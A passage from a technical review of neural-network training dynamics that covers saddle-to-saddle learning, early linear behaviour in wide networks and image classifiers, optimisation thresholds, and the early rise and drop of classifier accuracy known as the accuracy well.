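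For k = 2, the threshold in step 3 is the time when the integral of 2Ū_j equals ln(1/n_j(0)). In a linear network with one output, an aligned unit has Ū_j = Γ/2, so this time is (1/Γ) ln(1/n_j(0)), which matches the linear theory.

### An example: addition on a clock

Kunin and colleagues applied the procedure to modular addition, in which sums wrap around to zero at a fixed number N, as on a clock. They chose a template vector with N entries and represented each number a by the template shifted by a places. Given two numbers in this form, the network had to return the template shifted by their sum. Its activation function was u², so it had no linear phase.

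A template is a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. Kunin and colleagues prove that the utility of a dormant unit is largest when all its weights form cosine waves of the strongest frequency in the template, with a fixed relation between their phases. The utility has no other local maxima, so almost every dormant unit turns towards that frequency. Six or more such units can fit this frequency completely. Subtracting that frequency from the template leaves a problem of the same form, so the remaining units turn towards the next strongest frequency.

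The simulation used N = 20, 18 hidden units, and a template containing three frequencies with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. Learning a frequency with coefficient c lowers the loss by c²/N, so the predicted loss levels are 6.56, 1.56, 0.31 and 0. The largest possible utility is proportional to c³, so it is one eighth as large for the second frequency as for the first. Gradient descent learned the three frequencies in the predicted order, and running the procedure numerically from the same starting weights closely reproduced the course of training. By the end, the hidden units had formed three groups, one for each frequency.

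The analysis simplifies the procedure by treating a whole group of units as becoming active at once, instead of one at a time. Its formula for the waiting time also assumes that units align instantly, so it gives only a lower bound on the wait.

Diagonal linear networks, in which each regression coefficient is a product of two weights, are the only case where Kunin and colleagues have proved that the procedure matches gradient flow. As ε goes to zero, the procedure yields the same sequence of saddles and waiting times that Scott Pesme and Nicolas Flammarion derived for gradient flow in 2023. In a diagonal network, a coefficient can change sign only by first returning to its tiny starting value, which is why step 5 lets units become dormant again. For fully connected linear networks with correlated inputs, the match is a conjecture supported by simulations. For a simplified transformer, the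 procedure recovers an earlier analysis. Whether it describes other networks is an open question, and it does not extend to more than two layers.

### Why some networks grow one unit at a time

A procedure that activates units singly can be accurate even if hundreds of units grow together, provided that these units act as one. Zhang and colleagues determine when they do. They study invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves once it is inside. On each of these sets, the network computes a function that a narrower network could also compute:

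| Activation | Relation between units that training preserves | What can increase step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Two units have equal weights | Number of different units |
| σ(0) = 0 | A unit has zero weights | Number of nonzero units |
| ReLU | One unit is a positive multiple of another | Number of directions, and so of kinks |
| Identity | The units' weights are linearly dependent | Rank |

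A wide network inherits saddles from narrower ones. If a disturbance at one of these saddles breaks exactly one of the relations in the table, it puts the network on the manifold of the next larger width. The network then follows that manifold to a new stationary point, where another disturbance can repeat the process. If training stays near these paths, it passes through solutions that need one, two, three and more units. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of linear, ReLU, convolutional and quadratic networks and of simplified attention layers. The saddles visited in all these simulations involved zero, proportional or linearly dependent units, and never pairs of nonzero copies that would be stationary for any activation.

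It is harder to explain why training should stay near the paths. In linear networks it does so because the strongest mode outgrows the others, and in quadratic networks because the largest unit does. The equation dn/dt = n² is a simple model of the quadratic case. If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the second has reached only about 0.009 when the first reaches 1. The step from this separation to a whole sequence of saddles is heuristic.

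Equal singular values remove every plateau after the first in a linear network. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, they only shortened the plateaus of a simplified attention layer, because its units still started at different sizes. Another simulation started a linear network from large, low-rank weights with a small perturbation added. The loss fell immediately, and the plateaus came later. Plateaus therefore seem to depend more on how close the weights are to an invariant manifold than on how close they are to the origin.

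For tanh, this mechanism stops working right after the linear phase. All units then lie along one direction but have different sizes. In a linear network, two such units are equivalent to a single unit, and the same is true of two units in a ReLU network that point the same way. But two tanh units of different sizes are not equivalent to a single tanh unit, and training does not keep their weights proportional. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. The activation u tanh u, which is quadratic near zero, did produce these dynamics in their simulations.

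One hidden unit can fit the target tanh(3b·x) exactly, so a process that activates one unit at a time would finish after one drop in the loss. But in a wide tanh network with small Gaussian starting weights, many units of similar size grow together during the linear phase. By the width estimates given earlier, they reach the linear solution while their pre-activations are still small, and fit the rest of the target only later. The unit-by-unit description therefore conflicts with the linear approximation in the networks where that approximation works best.

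### Homogeneous networks near later saddles

*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies later saddles in networks of any depth. The theory requires the output to be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. This holds for networks whose activations are ReLU, leaky ReLU, or powers of these, but not for tanh or GELU networks.

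At some saddles, some hidden units have zero incoming and outgoing weights. Gradient flow that starts close enough to such a saddle provably stays nearby for a long time. During this time, the weights of those units remain small but converge in direction, as they do near the origin. In the limiting direction, the lengths of each unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors are proportional, so if one is zero, the other is too. The proof uses the fact that, near the saddle, the network's output splits into a part that does not depend on the small weights and a part that is homogeneous in them.

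The theorem assumes that training is already near the saddle. An earlier result by the same researchers shows that a homogeneous network approaches a saddle after it leaves the origin, but the evidence for what happens next is experimental. In their simulations, gradient descent left one such saddle and approached another. If a unit's weights were nearly zero at the first saddle, they stayed nearly zero until the network reached the second.

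This pattern suggested a training method called neuron pursuit. It starts with one hidden unit in each layer and trains the network by gradient descent. The algorithm then chooses where to add a unit and what starting weights to give it, trains the enlarged network, and repeats. Kumar and Haupt show in numerical experiments that networks can learn this way, but this does not establish that ordinary training of a large network follows the same path.

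*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* shows that, in the best direction for escaping the saddle at the origin, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. This factor grows with depth, reaching two at layer 16, so deeper layers are closer to rank one. Similar behaviour has not been proved for later saddles.

### How more data can stop a network from fitting its training set

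*Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves that a ReLU network trained on enough noisy examples can stay near the linear solution forever, even if it has far more hidden units than examples. The paper defines the optimisation threshold as the number of examples beyond which training no longer reaches a perfect fit.

The theorem assumes labels y = w⋆·x + noise, with x and −x equally likely. The explanation begins with early alignment, when the units turn towards the extremal vectors of G. In practice G is an average over n training examples, so when n is small, the noise in individual labels affects it strongly. There can also be a great many extremal vectors, on the order of 2^n for n orthogonal inputs. The units then spread over many directions, which later allows them to fit individual examples.

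As n grows, the noise averages out and the gradient of G approaches its infinite-data value. The error is of order √(d log n / n) times the typical length of yx, uniformly over all directions of w, where d is the input dimension. With infinite data from this linear model, G has only two extremal vectors, one along β and one along −β. Units with positive output weights therefore gather near β, and units with negative output weights gather near −β.

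From then on, the units near β are all active on the same half of the examples and behave as one unit. They grow until they reach the least-squares fit on that half. The units near −β do the same on the other half. The final function is

f(x) = σ(v₊·x) − σ(−v₋·x)

where v₊ and v₋ are the two least-squares fits. Both are estimates of w⋆, so f is nearly linear. No units are left in other directions to fit the noise, and the network has reached a local minimum of the training loss. Unlike a saddle, this point has no downhill direction that tiny weights could slowly follow, and longer training does not help.

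The theorem requires n to be at least of order d³ log d. It holds for any width, provided that the starting scale is at most of order 1/d. The factor of d³ comes from the sampling error and an assumption about the inputs. The inputs have length about √d, so the sampling error in the extremal vectors is of order √(d² log n / n). The theorem assumes that no input lies within an angle of order 1/√d of the plane perpendicular to w⋆. To divide the examples correctly, the two groups of units must point within that angle of the right direction, which requires n to exceed d³ by a logarithmic factor.

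This gap around the plane and the requirement that each output weight start at least twice as large as the length of its input vector are both artificial assumptions. Boursier and Flammarion dropped both in their experiments. They trained 10,000 hidden units on Gaussian inputs with d = 5 and found that the outcome changed at a threshold of about 3,000 training examples. With 500 examples, the network fitted the training set perfectly, and 69 per cent of its units were poorly aligned with the least-squares solution (cosine similarity below 0.9 in magnitude). With 5,000 examples, it no longer fitted the training set perfectly, and 91 per cent of its units were well aligned. The remaining units reduced the training loss slightly below that of least squares.

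Whether stopping early in this sense is good depends on what the network fails to fit. In the theorem, the network leaves only noise unfitted, and its error on new data exceeds the unavoidable noise level by only order d/n, which vanishes as the data set grows. For a network that fits noisy labels perfectly in a fixed dimension, earlier work found that this excess either stays above zero or grows without bound. In the experiments, too, the network's test loss was much higher than that of least squares below the threshold and only slightly higher above it.

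The same mechanism hurts generalisation when the part of the data the network leaves unfitted reflects the true rule. In the three-point example described earlier, the network stopped at a linear fit, so if the labels reflect a real V-shaped relationship, the network misses it on new data as well. Failing to reach zero training loss is therefore evidence of good generalisation only if there is reason to think the remaining error is noise.

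Step size is a competing explanation for why the networks don't fit the data perfectly. Dan Qiao and colleagues argued in 2024 that, for data with one input variable, gradient descent with finite steps cannot settle at solutions that fit many noisy labels because these solutions are unstable. Boursier and Flammarion found that networks still failed to fit the data when the steps were arbitrarily small, so instability cannot be the only cause. Both mechanisms may operate in practice.

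It is also unclear how far the theory extends beyond the ReLU. Similar thresholds appeared in further experiments with GELU activations, a more complex target, or the optimiser Adam. But the proof relies on a loss of directions that is specific to ReLU and leaky ReLU networks, so the GELU result needs another explanation. Other researchers have found that diffusion models, which generate images, and transformers that learn regression from examples in their input stop fitting their training data perfectly when the data set is large. Nobody has established whether early alignment is the cause.

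### General data and the time spent at later saddles

No theorem describes the full course of training for general data. Tsoy and Konstantinov say the key difficulty is the lack of universal invariants, quantities that training preserves on every data set and that would reveal which features the network learns. The balance law does not determine the directions of the units. Most proofs therefore assume that the data are linearly separable, nearly orthogonal or very high-dimensional. Tsoy and Konstantinov avoid these assumptions by working with G, but their general analysis ends when the weights reach a small constant size, and it does not identify the learned features explicitly.

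The length of later plateaus is known only in special cases. On orthogonal inputs, the ReLU network stays near its second saddle for a time of about (1/‖D₋‖ − 1/‖D₊‖) ln(1/ε). If the inputs are not orthogonal, units near that saddle can still be changing direction, which changes their growth rate. A formula for the plateau's length would have to account for both direction and growth together.

For smooth activations, *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks* gives a lower limit on how long the plateau after the first descent lasts. It considers tanh-like networks with white, symmetric inputs, Γ = 1, and starting weights of size H^(−s) with s > ½. The first descent ends at about time (s − ½) ln H, which agrees with the half-learning time of a linear network. As the width grows, the plateau outlasts any fixed multiple of ln H. This is consistent with the earlier estimate that a cubic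 feature takes a time of order H to learn, but also with √H or (ln H)². In the experiments, the loss began to fall again as the units' weights separated. The explanation for this is heuristic, and the plateau's length has no proven upper limit.

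## Early linear learning in wide networks and image classifiers

The theory so far assumes very small starting weights. With ordinary starting weights, pre-activations are of order one, so the hidden units are strongly nonlinear from the first step. Yet many networks that start this way also begin by learning a nearly linear function. That alone does not make them similar to a linear network, because linear regression also learns linear functions, but at different speeds than a linear network does. Most experiments on image classifiers support only the weaker claim that the early function is nearly linear.

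### Why a wide network can begin with linear regression

In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Wei Hu and colleagues analyse a two-layer network with d inputs and the scaling

f(x) = (1/√H) [a_1 σ(w_1·x/√d) + … + a_H σ(w_H·x/√d)]

The entries of each w_j start as standard Gaussian samples, and each a_j starts as 1 or −1. Every unit has a partner with the same input weights and the opposite output weight, so the network's initial output is zero even though the weights are not small.

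Suppose that only the first layer trains. The neural tangent kernel, used earlier to track silent alignment, is then

K(x, x′) = (x·x′/d) × (average over units of σ′(w_j·x/√d) σ′(w_j·x′/√d))

Two random inputs in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a random unit's pre-activations on them are nearly independent. In a wide network, the product of σ′ at the two pre-activations, averaged over units, is therefore close to ζ², where ζ = E[σ′(g)] for a standard Gaussian g. The kernel is then approximately ζ² x·x′/d plus a small constant, which is the kernel of linear regression with an intercept. For odd activations such as tanh, the constant is zero.

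The average slope ζ replaces the slope at zero, α. For tanh, ζ is about 0.61, while α is 1. For the ReLU, whose slope at zero is undefined, ζ is 1/2.

The theorem requires inputs with mean zero and total variance d, built from independent variables by a linear map, with no direction of very large variance. The labels can be arbitrary numbers between −1 and 1. For a fixed δ between 0 and 1/4, the width H and the number of examples n must both be at least of order d^(1+δ). Then, with high probability, the mean squared difference between the network and the linear model on the training data is at most a negative power of d at every step up to

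T = c d log d / η

where η is the learning rate and c is a constant. A similar bound holds for new data. If no direction of the inputs has very small variance, linear regression needs only about d/η steps to learn most of the solution. The agreement then lasts until both models are close to the best linear fit.

The lower limit on n arises because the approximation of the kernel fails when x = x′, as an input is not perpendicular to itself. This creates an error of order one in the n × n matrix of kernel values. The largest eigenvalue of the linear kernel's matrix is of order n/d, so the error is negligible only if n is much larger than d. The width condition keeps the average over units close to its expected value. It is mild compared with those in most theories based on the tangent kernel, since H can be far smaller than n. Up to time T, the first layer moves by only a small fraction of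 its starting size, but the network can leave this lazy regime afterwards.

### The length of the input as an extra feature

Training the second layer also lets the network learn to respond to the length of x, because the average output of a random unit depends on that length. The matching model is still linear in its weights, but it has one feature that linear regression on x lacks, a quadratic function of ‖x‖/√d.

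In high dimensions ‖x‖/√d is close to 1 for almost every input, so this feature often makes no visible difference. To show that it can matter, Hu and colleagues trained a ReLU network on the target ‖x‖/√d + σ(a·x), for a fixed vector a. The model with the feature predicted the network's test loss much better than the model without it.

For activations whose average E[σ(g)] is not zero, such as the ReLU, training the second layer also requires more width, of order d^(2+δ), and smaller steps. For odd activations, the extra feature vanishes and the milder width condition is enough. When both layers train, their kernels add, and the network again stays close to a linear model early in training.

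### Tests on synthetic data and images

Hu and colleagues tested the prediction with 50 Gaussian inputs, 20,000 training examples and 256 hidden units. The activation was the error function, an odd, S-shaped curve like tanh. For about 1,000 steps, the network and the linear model had indistinguishable training and test losses and gave nearly equal outputs on individual test examples. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network continued to improve. As the theorem predicts, the difference between them shrank when the number of inputs increased.

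The image experiments go beyond the theorem. They used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cats and horses, each reduced to 192 numbers, and two networks with four hidden layers. One network was fully connected with 512 units per layer, and the other was convolutional, applying the same small filters across the whole image. Hu and colleagues split the test error into a part that a linear function of the inputs could remove and a nonlinear part that it could not. For about 1,000 steps, both parts of the networks' error closely followed those of the linear model. The networks began to reduce the nonlinear part only after that.

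With full-size images, the early agreement was again very good on MNIST and for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, but it ended sooner for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The theory for convolutional networks covers only a single, infinitely wide convolutional layer with large filters.

### Two different reasons for early linearity

The table compares the two routes to a nearly linear function.

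| | Small starting weights, smooth activation | Ordinary starting weights, wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations at the start | Close to zero | Of order one |
| Why the function is nearly linear | Each unit stays in its linear range | The nonlinear effects of many random units average out on high-dimensional inputs |
| Model that matches training | Linear network | Linear regression, sometimes with the length feature |
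| Loss at the start | A plateau of order log(1/ε) | Falls at once |
| Learning of several modes with white inputs | Strongest first | All at the same rate |

An experiment can tell the two routes apart by the differences in the last two rows. Comparing only the network's outputs with the best linear fit cannot distinguish them, because both routes lead to that fit.

### Classifiers match a linear classifier first

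Hu and colleagues were trying to explain an earlier experimental finding from *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019), which measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier can account for. Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks with standard random starting weights on four two-class tasks. Three were image tasks, and the fourth had 100 Gaussian inputs and labels from a linear function plus a sine wave. The best linear classifiers reached about 87 per cent accuracy on the MNIST task and between 58 and 80 per cent on the others.

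Their measure comes from information theory. Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the true label. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the amount of information that F gives about Y, and I(F;Y|L) is the amount that F still adds once L is known. The difference

μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for.

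Nakkiran and colleagues evaluated μ at the moment when the network first performed as well as the linear classifier. On the four tasks, μ was between 74 and 80 per cent of I(F;Y). As a control, they replaced the linear classifier with an equally accurate classifier that made its errors at random, and the share fell to between 2 and 52 per cent. The early networks therefore resembled linear classifiers in more than accuracy. But a fifth to a quarter of their success remained unexplained, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the linear classifier explains almost all of it. The contrast with the control was weakest on MNIST, where the control reached 52 per cent. On one CIFAR-10 task, where many linear classifiers do about equally well, the researchers chose the one that best reproduced the network's predictions, which makes agreement more likely.

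After this first phase, the network became more accurate than the linear classifier, but μ stayed about the same, even when training continued until the network fitted every training example. The network kept classifying correctly the examples that the linear classifier got right, and it learned to classify others correctly too. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar progression when they compared an 18-layer network with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers, although the phases were less distinct for the deeper ones.

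Their proof that a simple rule can survive in this way covers only linear models. In their example, one coordinate of the input agrees with the label except in a fraction p of cases, and each example has another coordinate that lets the model memorise it. If training starts near the simple rule, the model eventually fits all its training examples, including the noisy ones, and still reaches an accuracy of about 1 − p on new data.

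These measurements cover only the network's predictions on the data, not its weights or its outputs on other inputs. In one example, a three-layer network was trained on data that lay almost on a line, with labels from a linear rule and 10 per cent noise. After a few hundred steps, its predictions on the data agreed closely with those of a linear classifier, but its decision boundary was strongly curved in regions away from the data.

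### Means and covariances before finer statistics

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) instead studied which properties of the data a network uses at each stage of training. They began with a single neuron that separates two classes. Its decision boundary is a straight line throughout training, so the function never becomes more complex, but the line's direction changes. The weights first point along the difference between the two class means, then towards Fisher's linear discriminant, which also accounts for the covariance within the classes. Finally, fourth-order statistics turn the weights towards the best boundary.

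With two equally common classes labelled 1 and −1, the first direction, β, is half the difference between the class means, and the second, the linear solution Σ⁻¹β, points along Fisher's discriminant. A linear network trained on the squared loss also turns from the first direction to the second, but it then stops turning because its training depends on the data only through Σ and β.

To study larger networks, Refinetti and colleagues made a series of artificial copies of the CIFAR-10 training set, each reproducing more of its statistics than the last. They trained the same 18-layer network on each copy, from the same starting weights, and tested it on real images.

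| Training images | What they reproduce | Steps with the same test accuracy as training on real images |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| Images from one generative adversarial network per class | Also some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

The same order appeared in a two-layer network, other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It also appeared in a network that had already been trained on another image collection, ImageNet, and started with large, strongly correlated weights. This order of learning therefore does not require small or random starting weights.

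The 50 steps on the Gaussian copy are consistent with a linear network but do not prove that the network acts as one. With the squared loss, a linear network would train identically on the copy and on the real images, because the class means and covariances determine both Σ and the input-output correlation. But a quadratic classifier can also use differences between the class covariances, which the copy preserves.

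Refinetti and colleagues also point out that expanding the network around its starting weights cannot explain the whole pattern. Such an expansion soon fails in a network that learns features, but a network trained on the diffusion copy kept matching one trained on the real images for almost all of training.

Two networks with equal test accuracy may still make different decisions. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on altered or synthetic ones. In one test, they changed the brightness values of each pixel so that their distribution matched that of another class, while largely preserving the correlations between pixels. A dog edited to match the goldfish class still looks like a dog, with slightly redder fur. Yet between about 16 and 4,096 training steps,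 all the networks tended to assign edited images to the new class, most strongly at about step 512.

In the other test, Belrose and colleagues generated random images that had the means and covariances of the real classes but as little other structure as possible. The CIFAR-10 versions look nothing like planes or cats to a person. The networks' loss on these images still fell early in training, then rose again as the networks came to rely on higher-order statistics.

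They extended the idea to text by proving that the frequencies of single words and short word sequences correspond to means and higher moments. In the Pythia language models, the loss on text generated from these frequencies also fell and then rose. It fell again later in training because the models learned to infer a text's statistics while processing it.

Research from 2025 has continued mainly in this direction. According to *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of training dynamics, Chang and Bergen found that early in training, language models form a subnetwork that predicts a word from the previous one. Michaelov and colleagues found that predictions correlate with single-word frequencies very early on. *Position* also raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first and that frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple, which would be another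 explanation for all these results.

### Accuracy can rise and fall while the loss is flat

Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network keeps the linear classifier it learns first, but a network trained from small initial weights can lose that classifier. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, trained classifiers from such weights and repeatedly saw accuracy rise quickly, drop sharply and recover much later. Accuracy rose while the loss was nearly flat, and was usually lowest around when the loss began to fall.

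This is possible because a classifier chooses the class with the largest output, however small all the outputs are.

Linear networks show how the drop comes about. Take white inputs, one output per class and a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The linear solution is then the correlation matrix B, with modes s₁q₁r₁ᵀ + s₂q₂r₂ᵀ + …. While the output of a two-layer network is negligible, averaging the early exponential solution over random starting weights of scale ε gives

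W2W1 ≈ Hε² [sinh(2s₁t) q₁r₁ᵀ + sinh(2s₂t) q₂r₂ᵀ + …]

Training then passes through three stages.

In the organisation stage, t is small and sinh(2s_k t) is close to 2s_k t, so the matrix is close to 2Hε²t B. All modes are present in the right proportions, and the network classifies as the full linear solution does, even though its weights are still tiny. The random part left over from the initial weights has a relative size of order 1/(t√H), so a wide network reaches this stage earlier and with less randomness.

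**Bottleneck.** Later, the strongest mode outgrows the rest. For two modes of strength 1 and 0.5, the correct ratio is 2, but the formula gives 2.01 at time 0.1 and about 148 at time 5. By time 5, the network classifies almost as the first mode alone would.

Once the output is large enough to reduce the loss, the network learns the modes one after another and recovers the full linear classifier.

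The first mode alone is a very poor classifier for a simple reason. Its output for any input is a number times the fixed vector q₁. If the number is positive, the largest output is always at the largest entry of q₁, and if it is negative, always at the smallest. The network can therefore choose only two classes. With ten equally common classes its accuracy cannot exceed 20 per cent, and with 100 classes it cannot exceed 2 per cent. Gusev and colleagues computed both accuracies on the training images of five data sets, after centring and whitening the inputs:

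| Data set | Full linear solution | First mode only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.9% | 20.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 83.1% | 20.0% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.7% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.2% | 1.9% |

The first mode can classify more points correctly than the full solution. In a constructed example with eight points and three classes, the first mode classifies six correctly and the full solution five.

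With two classes and a single output, B has only one mode, so this bottleneck cannot occur. That may partly explain why Nakkiran and colleagues, who studied two-class tasks from ordinary starting weights, saw no such loss.

### What the theorems establish

For two-layer linear networks with white inputs, Gusev and colleagues prove that two times exist that do not depend on ε or on the random weights, one for the organisation stage and a later one for the bottleneck. With probability approaching one as ε goes to zero and then the width goes to infinity, the accuracy equals that of the full solution at the first time and that of the strongest mode at the second. Modes that tie for the largest singular value count together as the strongest mode. Up to the second time, the size of the output and the change in the loss both go to zero. If the network has at least as many hidden units as B has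 modes, the network later returns permanently to the full solution.

The theorem requires a gap between the largest singular value and the rest. It also requires the winning class to lead by more than a fixed margin on every example. The second condition can be restrictive for large problems.

One extreme case does not satisfy this condition and needs a separate proof. In this case, each of p inputs has a label drawn at random from p possible labels. If n_c inputs share label c, the corresponding mode has strength √n_c, so common labels grow faster than rare ones. In the limit where p and H grow in proportion, accuracy rises to 100 per cent during training, falls to zero and returns to 100 per cent. The random part of the output causes the fall, since the averaged formula alone keeps the largest output at the correct label for every input. For an input with a rare label of strength s, the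 correct output grows like H e^(2st), but a common label of strength s′ adds a random output of order √H e^((s+s′)t). The random output exceeds the correct one once e^((s′−s)t) is greater than about √H. For H = 10,000 and s′ − s = 1, this happens at about t = 4.6.

The final recovery requires H to exceed about 63 per cent of p, because a random assignment uses about 63 per cent of the labels. In an experiment with 512 inputs, the assignment used 328 labels, and a network with 512 hidden units recovered fully. Networks with 8 and 64 hidden units could not fit the target exactly. Their accuracy was very high early in training, then settled at a much lower level even though their loss kept falling.

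The first two stages also occur in linear networks with three or more layers if the largest singular value is unique. They do so with probability approaching one for three layers, but for more layers the proof only guarantees a probability of at least one half. Gusev and colleagues prove that these deeper networks recover if their weights start aligned with the modes, but nobody has proved this for random starting weights.

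### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and cases without a well

The experiments on nonlinear networks go beyond the proofs. On MNIST, Gusev and colleagues trained ReLU networks with no biases and one hidden layer of up to 8,192 units. The well, a drop in accuracy after an early peak, appeared with all five random seeds and with both squared loss and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It also appeared with stochastic gradient descent, with and without momentum, and was shallower with the Adam optimiser. Larger starting weights made accuracy rise more steadily, and wider networks generally had a higher early peak and a deeper drop.

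Near the bottom of the well, a much smaller share of the hidden units contributed to the differences between classes, and the network assigned almost all test images to very few classes. Both changes reversed during the recovery, though the share of contributing units did not return to its starting level. This pattern resembles the linear bottleneck, but the cause may be different.

On CIFAR-10, a network with two convolutional layers showed the same pattern when its weights started at scale 10⁻⁴. Accuracy rose clearly above chance, fell almost back to chance and rose again, all before or around the time the loss left its plateau. At a starting scale of 4 × 10⁻³, the loss fell almost immediately and accuracy showed no marked dip. Test accuracy followed the same course as training accuracy, so the early classifier had learned something that carried over to new data. Each curve came from a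 single run.

Several controls show that small starting weights are not enough:

- **Linear regression.** With white inputs, training moves the matrix in a straight line from its starting point to the linear solution. Once an example receives the same class as in the linear solution, it keeps it. Accuracy can therefore never fall by more than the linear solution's own error rate. On MNIST, Gusev and colleagues found no marked well in this model even at a starting scale of 10⁻⁹, while linear networks with two and three layers had pronounced ones.
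- **An output bias.** Adding a trainable constant to each output removed the early peak and the marked well on MNIST, whereas biases in the hidden layer did not. A likely reason is that the output biases do not depend on the small weights for their growth. They quickly become larger than the part of the output that depends on the image, so every image receives the same class.
- **Equally strong modes.** If every input has a label of its own, all singular values are equal. In a large two-layer linear network, accuracy then rises to 100 per cent and stays there, even if the network is too narrow to fit the target exactly. But a three-layer network did develop a well on this task, and the theory does not yet explain it.

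The first control separates the two kinds of early linearity: a linear network passes through the bottleneck, and linear regression does not.

### Equal losses do not mean equal classifications

In the example with random labels, a network that classifies everything correctly can have practically the same loss as one that classifies almost everything wrongly. A nonlinear network and a linear one with matching loss curves on the plateau may therefore assign different classes to most inputs. The escape law successfully predicts when the loss leaves its plateau on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it concerns only a single output and the time of escape, so it does not show whether the two networks assign the same classes.

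A stricter test compares the two networks' classifications of the same inputs, or divides the difference between their outputs by the size of those outputs. Hu and colleagues measured this relative difference from the linear model on the images of cats and horses, and found that it stayed small for about the first 1,000 steps.
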